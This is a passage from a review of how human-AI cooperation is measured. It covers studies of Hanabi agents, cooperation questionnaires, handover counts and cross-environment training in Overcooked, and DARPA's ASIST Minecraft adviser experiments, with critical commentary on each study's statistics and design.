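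Larger gaps take fewer games to detect. Cyclone, the agent that won the contest Kantack describes, averaged 16.5 points with people, about 4 more than an off-belief agent. In the invented example above, detecting a 4-point gap would take only 16 × 9 / 16 = 9 independent games per agent.

Cyclone weighs 12 hand-picked factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Kantack first set the weights to imitate 376 of his own decisions, then trained a second version to play well with this imitation. He suggests that Cyclone may be a better partner than a human, but that comparison comes from an earlier test with only two people.

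### Predicting which agents people will like

Asking people about every new agent is slow, so in 2025 Siu and colleagues looked for measurements from games between AI agents that would predict people's opinions of an agent. They recruited 241 people and used eight Hanabi agents, including one that moved at random. Each person played with two of the agents and rated each on six statements about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability. The researchers added up these answers to get a teamwork rating.

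The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with that rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with different kinds of AI partner | 0.37 | 0.05 |
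| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's move is tied to the partner's last move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The second column is more useful because it leaves out the random agent, which is already known to be a bad partner. Without that agent, the team's score explains only 4% (0.20²) of the variation in ratings. People gave low ratings to the two agents that did best with other kinds of AI partner (one was an other-play agent), so this kind of cross-play would have been a poor guide to which agents people liked.

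Some measurements from AI-only games predict the ratings better than the score people actually achieved, a result Siu and colleagues call surprising. The comparison is uneven because each AI-only measurement is an average over many games, while a person's score comes from three games and depends heavily on luck, which weakens its correlation with the ratings.

The study also used only eight agents, three of which were versions of off-belief learning. Each AI-only measurement therefore has at most eight different values, however many people rate the agents. With so few agents, it's hard to tell whether people liked varied moves or just liked a few agents that happened to make them.

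The researchers also estimate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded known playable cards one percentage point more often. However, only the random agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

There is more direct evidence that people dislike obvious mistakes. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% were for cards the agent should have known it couldn't play.

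The off-belief agents were among the highest rated, so people don't dislike learned agents as such. SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings, although people had clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. The players' experience may explain the change. Most of the 2021 group were experienced, whereas 148 of the 241 people in 2025 rated their familiarity with Hanabi below 4 out of 7. Beginners in 2021 also rated the two agents about the same.

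### Questionnaires about cooperation

Researchers often write their own survey questions, which makes it hard to compare studies. Attig and colleagues developed two standard questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example about whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

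In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The table gives their average ratings.

| | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
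| Teaming: the person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On both questionnaires, players' ratings of the learned agent differed clearly from their ratings of the other two partners. Players rated the human partner slightly higher than the rule-based agent on perceived cooperativity (p = 0.02), but the difference on the teaming scale as a whole was not significant.

People rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. Attig's team suggests that people may think well of themselves, or that Hanabi gives them little choice about whether to cooperate. In either case, these three statements are a poor measure of the partner in Hanabi, and including them in the total makes the partners look more alike.

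The low ratings for the learned agent are weak evidence about learned agents in general. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) had found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with the partners they had trained with. The students were therefore rating an agent that was likely to play badly with them.

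It's also unclear how far the first questionnaire measures cooperation rather than skill. Its ratings correlated strongly with how competent people thought their partner was (0.67 to 0.84 in the Hanabi games). Attig and colleagues haven't yet compared the ratings with scores or mistakes. That comparison would show whether a partner can seem cooperative while the team does badly.

### Counting handovers in Overcooked

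Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation from the players' actions instead of their opinions. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates a condition the second requires.

Suppose Alice puts an onion on the counter in Counter Circuit, and Bob picks it up and adds it to a soup. Bob could pick up the onion only because Alice's action made "onion on counter" true. The researchers call this interdependence "constructive" if the onion ends up in a soup that the team needs and the players don't simply pass it back and forth.

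The study tested four agents with people in two Overcooked kitchens. All four methods, FCP, MEP, COLE and HSP, train an agent with a varied pool of partners. FCP stands for fictitious co-play, and HSP, from Yu's team, gives the training partners hidden preferences. In the table, "handovers" is the number of constructive interdependencies per game, and "ignored" is the share of people's offers, such as an onion left on the counter, that the agent didn't take up.

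| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, a team's score was only weakly correlated with how often the players helped each other (r = 0.19). The COLE teams served almost four soups a game, which takes about 11 onions, but averaged fewer than two handovers. The players were mostly working separately, which a researcher could not have known from the scores alone.

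In Forced Coordination, scores and handovers rose together (r = 0.81). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation there, but the kitchen's design makes this correlation almost inevitable, because every soup needs at least four handovers, for three onions and a dish. Each soup earns 20 points, so at four handovers per soup, the COLE teams' average score of 56.87 corresponds to 56.87 ÷ 20 × 4 = 11.37 handovers, exactly the average that Biswas and colleagues report. The other three averages match this calculation to within 2%. Counting handovers in this kitchen therefore gives almost no information beyond the score.

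The measure is more useful in Counter Circuit, but a low count there doesn't always mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who use different pots and stay out of each other's way may be cooperating sensibly without passing anything. A person may also put an onion down just to free their hands, which the measure would count as an offer.

A test with a scripted partner avoids that doubt. The researchers wrote a program that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. MEP ignored 76% of these onions, COLE ignored 89%, and the other two agents ignored all of them. The agents evidently mostly failed to respond to a partner that consistently cooperated.

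Biswas's team then trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with an extra reward for constructive interdependence. Handovers increased during training and the task score stayed about the same. The researchers haven't reported whether people work better with these agents or like them more.

### Observing trust during play

Both of Siu's studies measured trust by asking people about it. Researchers could also observe it in Hanabi, because players often have to decide whether to play a card based on an ambiguous hint. A person who trusts their partner will play the card rather than wait for a second hint or discard something else.

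Comparing these decisions with the actual cards would also show whether the trust was justified, which a high trust rating in a survey can't show. A person trusts the agent too little if they ignore its hints when those hints usually point to playable cards, and too much if they keep acting on the hints when they often mean something else.

Trust also takes time to develop, and none of these Hanabi studies gave people more than four games with the same partner. Regular players often discuss their mistakes after a game. Someone who finds an agent baffling after a few games might come to understand it with more play, or might stop playing with it.

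## Testing with new tasks as well as new partners

In most Overcooked studies, people play with an agent that has already practised extensively in the same kitchen. A high score there can't show whether the agent understands the task. One agent may have learned to fetch an onion and put it in the pot, while another has learned to walk to the third tile from the left and interact with whatever is there. Both make the same moves and get the same score until somebody moves the onions.

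Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, demonstrate the problem with a small game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn 3 points for each timestep they spend on different green squares. Every timestep costs 1 point. A perfect pair takes three timesteps to reach the squares, so in 100 timesteps it earns

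97 × (3 − 1) − 3 = 191

of a possible 200 points, or 0.955 of the maximum.

Self-play agents from different training runs did badly together even on the grid where they had trained. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a pool of partners, did better on that grid but failed when the researchers moved the squares and the starting positions. Agents that had trained on many random arrangements, but never on the original one, scored 0.931 on the original with unfamiliar partners.

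### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this kind for Overcooked. Agents practise in generated kitchens and then play in kitchens they have never seen.

The generator starts with an empty grid and adds 1 to 15 walls, the two cooks, and one or two of each kind of equipment. It doesn't check whether the cooks can make soup in the finished kitchen, and they can't in roughly a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens.

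The tests use the five standard kitchens and 32 simpler ones (a caption in the paper gives 28). Many of the simpler kitchens are mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a plain square room. A game counts as solved if the players deliver at least two soups.

Ruhdorfer's team compared four ways of choosing the practice kitchens. The table gives average scores when agents played with their own copies.

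| How the practice kitchens are chosen | Five standard kitchens | Simpler kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR: at random, with repeats of the most useful ones | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL: by making small edits to earlier kitchens | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED: by a second network that learns to design them | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| *For comparison: training in the five standard kitchens* | 216.8 | Not reported |

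A soup is worth 20 points, so even PAIRED's agents averaged less than one soup a game. They solved 14.6% of games in the standard kitchens, and the other three methods solved almost none. The same network earned about 217 points when it trained in the test kitchens, so it could learn the task, but it didn't learn to do it in kitchens it hadn't trained in.

Scores depended heavily on the kitchen's layout. PAIRED's agents averaged 31.5 points in medium-sized square kitchens and 4.7 in squeezed ones. They did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between the equipment.

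The challenge also pairs agents with unfamiliar partners, including two groups of 24 agents with different levels of skill. PAIRED's agents often did only slightly better with these partners than an agent that moved at random. This is weak evidence about coordination, because an agent that can barely make soup with a copy of itself will do badly with any partner.

### One agent, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues had much more success with a generator that produces only workable kitchens:

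1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes the equipment.
2. It places a pot, an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second set on the remaining walls.
3. It puts the cooks in random positions, with one in each half if a counter divides the room.
4. It turns some of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
5. It starts again if the result matches a standard kitchen.

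This can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. A single agent then practises in them with its own copy for 3 billion steps. With m standing for a kitchen, it learns to maximise

the average over kitchens m of J(π, π; m).

The researchers call this method cross-environment cooperation, or CEC. It uses ordinary self-play without a pool of partners, yet it helped agents play with new ones. In the five standard kitchens, CEC agents from different runs scored higher together than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, fictitious co-play or a method called E3T, even though the CEC agents hadn't trained there.

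E3T is a form of self-play that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's moves. E3T agents and fictitious co-play agents both scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens.

Practising in many kitchens may prepare an agent for new partners because the agent meets many more states, and Gessler and colleagues had traced most failures between unfamiliar partners in Overcooked to unfamiliar states. Jha's team also thinks that CEC agents learn general habits, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

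When the researchers specialised CEC agents by training them for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen, the agents got better cross-play scores in the standard kitchens but did worse than before in the 100 generated ones.

Eighty people then played 200-timestep games with the agents, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher than self-play and fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People still rated the CEC agents as better partners, and the extra-trained version had a clear lead over E3T in these ratings (p < 0.01). Players also collided with CEC least often.

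Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC loses points by adapting to people whose plans are poor. E3T also had the advantage of having already trained in the kitchen, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Agents trained in only one kitchen did very badly when they played with people in another, and participants found them the most frustrating partners.

### How new is a held-out kitchen?

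CEC had never seen the exact arrangement of equipment in the five standard kitchens, but it had practised in kitchens with the same walls. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that training this way assumes knowledge of the test. They retrained Jha's agents and tested them in 32 simpler kitchens of their own, where the agents averaged 0.46 points. Agents that had practised in Ruhdorfer's random kitchens averaged 13.1.

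Ruhdorfer's team calls this analysis preliminary, and a fuller one would be worthwhile. If the result holds up, CEC agents can cope with rearranged equipment in familiar rooms but not unfamiliar rooms. Testing in the 100 generated kitchens couldn't have shown this, because they came from the same generator as the practice kitchens. Researchers who report results in "unseen" kitchens should therefore say what the training and test kitchens have in common.

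### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha's team also varied the partners and the kitchens at once by adding E3T's randomly acting partner to CEC. The average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers thought the combined variety made learning too noisy and would need larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later made the combination work with a method called CECP, which has two training stages:

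1. Several partners each learn by self-play in a wide range of generated kitchens. The researchers keep early, middle and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play.
2. A new agent trains with partners from this pool, which no longer learn. Both the partner and the kitchen vary from game to game.

The new agent therefore learns to maximise

the average over kitchens m and partners π_P of J(π, π_P; m).

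It also has to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, z. From z and the agent's own next action a, another part of the network predicts the next state of the kitchen, s′. Training minimises the prediction loss

L_pred = the average of −ln p(s′ | z, a),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the state that followed.

Suppose the partner is standing beside a pot, holding an onion. The next state depends on whether the partner drops the onion in or walks away. The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the right outcome a probability of 0.9, and 1.39 if it gives 0.25. To keep the loss low, z has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. CECP agents trained without this loss did clearly worse in cross-play.

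The first test was a foraging game in which two agents must choose the same goal out of two, reach it and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new positions. CEC coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as CECP. Training in many environments evidently doesn't stop agents from forming conventions.

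In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although it hadn't trained in them and most of the other methods had. In 100 generated kitchens kept out of training, the methods that train in one kitchen failed, and CECP did better than CEC. CECP also scored highest when paired with programs that imitate human players.

CECP's partner pool scored 0.30 on one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. That is about the same as fictitious co-play (0.31) and lower than CoMeDi (0.43), which deliberately trains incompatible partners. CECP's lead therefore probably doesn't come from having more varied partners in any one kitchen.

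The agent seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more and the right-hand pot needs two. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the right-hand pot, which is closer, and leaves the rest to its partner. With a weak partner, it tends to use the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang's team cautions that z seems to capture a partner's general skill rather than specific intentions.

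### The human test covered two kitchens

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72. After a tutorial, each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP had the highest average score, by a statistically significant margin. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

Each person played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, the same two standard kitchens that Jha's team had used. CECP used Jha's method of generating kitchens, so the walls in these two were probably familiar to the agent too. Nobody played in any of the 100 generated kitchens, so the study can't show how well CECP would work with new people in a really unfamiliar room.

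The comparison also left out E3T, the only method that had outscored CEC with people in 2025. CECP ranked first, ahead of five other methods, but it may or may not do better than E3T.

A stronger human test would give each person a different generated kitchen and include some made by a different generator. A single CECP network can play in all of these kitchens. Chirra's coding agents also did well in newly designed kitchens, but each policy they write is a program for a particular task.

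### Minecraft rescue missions with AI advisers

Some of the largest studies of AI in human teams come from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), its researchers built their Minecraft missions from Malmo. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* describes an early study in which agents only observed, inferring what players had been taught and predicting which type of victim a player would rescue next.

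In the programme's third study, AI agents gave advice. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, describe the design. Teams of three searched a collapsed building for victims in two 17-minute missions:

- The medic identified and treated injuries, but treating a critical victim required a teammate nearby.
- The engineer cleared rubble and could see which rooms were likely to collapse.
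- The transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room.

Players talked freely over a voice connection. New rubble fell during the first mission, and the shared map went dark during the second. Of the 113 teams, 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had one of six AI advisers. The AI advisers could see what the players did and saw, but not where undiscovered victims were. They sent text messages and took no part in the rescue, so the study measures the value of advice rather than of an additional rescuer.

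Bendell's team sorted players beforehand by game skill and aptitude for teamwork. Its main comparison used only the second mission of the 53 teams that rated low on both or high on both. The type of adviser had no significant overall effect on the score (p = 0.38), but its effect depended on the team's rating (p = 0.02). AI advice helped the low-rated teams about as much as human advice did, and may have made the high-rated teams worse.

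This pattern is plausible because a team that is already doing well has less to gain from interruptions. But each condition without an AI adviser had only 14 or 15 teams, and the sorting split those into even smaller groups.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), who built one of the six advisers, report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even human advisers brought no significant improvement over having no adviser. Teams advised by the researchers' agent had the lowest mission scores, but they had also done worse on skill tests before the missions.

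One of the agent's messages pointed out that a player was ignoring requests. Ignored requests became less frequent afterwards in 12 of 18 missions. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Some improvement was also likely anyway, because the agent sent the message when the problem was already bad.

### Which messages helped?

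Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, compared the content of the messages with the scores in the second mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a victim's location | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Progress updates | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

The correlations use each message type's share of a team's messages. They don't prove that encouragement lowered the scores, because the six advisers favoured different messages and had different teams. Still, encouragement could easily have annoyed people in one mission, where an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

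In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the players' conversations. They sorted 222 missions into eight groups by the words people used, and average scores in these groups ranged from 421 to 635. A team's talk could shift from one pattern to another during a mission. These shifts differed significantly from those in teams without an adviser for all six AI advisers, but not for human advisers (p = 0.31).

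Chance may have given the unadvised condition better teams. Of its 28 missions, 16 fell into the three highest-scoring groups and 5 into the three lowest. For Pynadath's agent, the figures were 9 and 13. Jalal-Kamali's team sees this as a sign of uneven assignment. But the groups depend on what people said while the advisers were active, so bad advice could have produced the same figures. The skill tests that Pynadath's team mentions are better evidence of uneven assignment because players took them before receiving any advice.

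### Defusing bombs against the clock

The fourth ASIST study switched to a bomb disposal task. ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that the study produced data from 1,160 games and calls this the largest public dataset on human–AI teams. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 1,095 completed games. Only 276 people played them, and one person took part in 131, so the games are far from independent.

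The rules force players to depend on each other. A bomb may need a red, a green and a blue tool in that order, but each player can carry only two colours. The first tool starts a 15-second countdown, so a teammate with the missing colour has to be close by. Teams have ten minutes in the field, but the clock stops whenever they return to the shop to plan.

Players could type to each other, but could answer the AI adviser only by choosing from replies it had prepared. This avoided misunderstandings that the adviser would have had to handle in ordinary conversation. Teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork more highly, but their scores had little effect on how they rated the adviser. Players may not have thought of it as part of the team, so a good rating isn't evidence that it helped them win.

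### From a game to a physical task

These missions are closer to real work than Overcooked's shared kitchen is, but they are still games. The table compares them with a real rescue.

| | Overcooked | ASIST missions | A real rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | A fixed number of timesteps | 10 to 15 minutes in the field, with unlimited planning time in the bomb task | Victims may get worse, and nobody can stop the clock |
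| Speech | None | Voice or typed chat between players, text from the AI | Noise, interruptions and lost radio contact |
| Stakes | Points | Points, and players who can't move until a teammate frees them | Injury and death |
| Physical error | None: a legal move always works | Almost none, apart from hazards built into the game | Tools slip, sensors fail and people get tired |
| Goals | Serve as many soups as possible | Known scoring rules | People may disagree about whom to help first |

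*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes an AI adviser that helped a person manage six simulated search-and-rescue drones over a simulated town. Operators had five minutes to set up the system and 20 minutes to find as many targets as possible. The researchers collected training data in one half of the town and tested the adviser in the other, so the test streets were absent from the training data but belonged to the same map.

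Jha's and Zhang's teams both mention household robots as a goal but tested their agents only in games. A robot in a real kitchen would face errors that agents can't practise handling in Overcooked. Making and serving one soup takes at least nine interactions: picking up three onions, putting them in the pot, fetching a dish, filling it and serving it. In the game, each of these always works. If a robot managed each one 95% of the time, it would complete all nine without a slip only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). It would have to notice when it had dropped something, and its partner would have to work out whether an onion had been dropped or left out on purpose.
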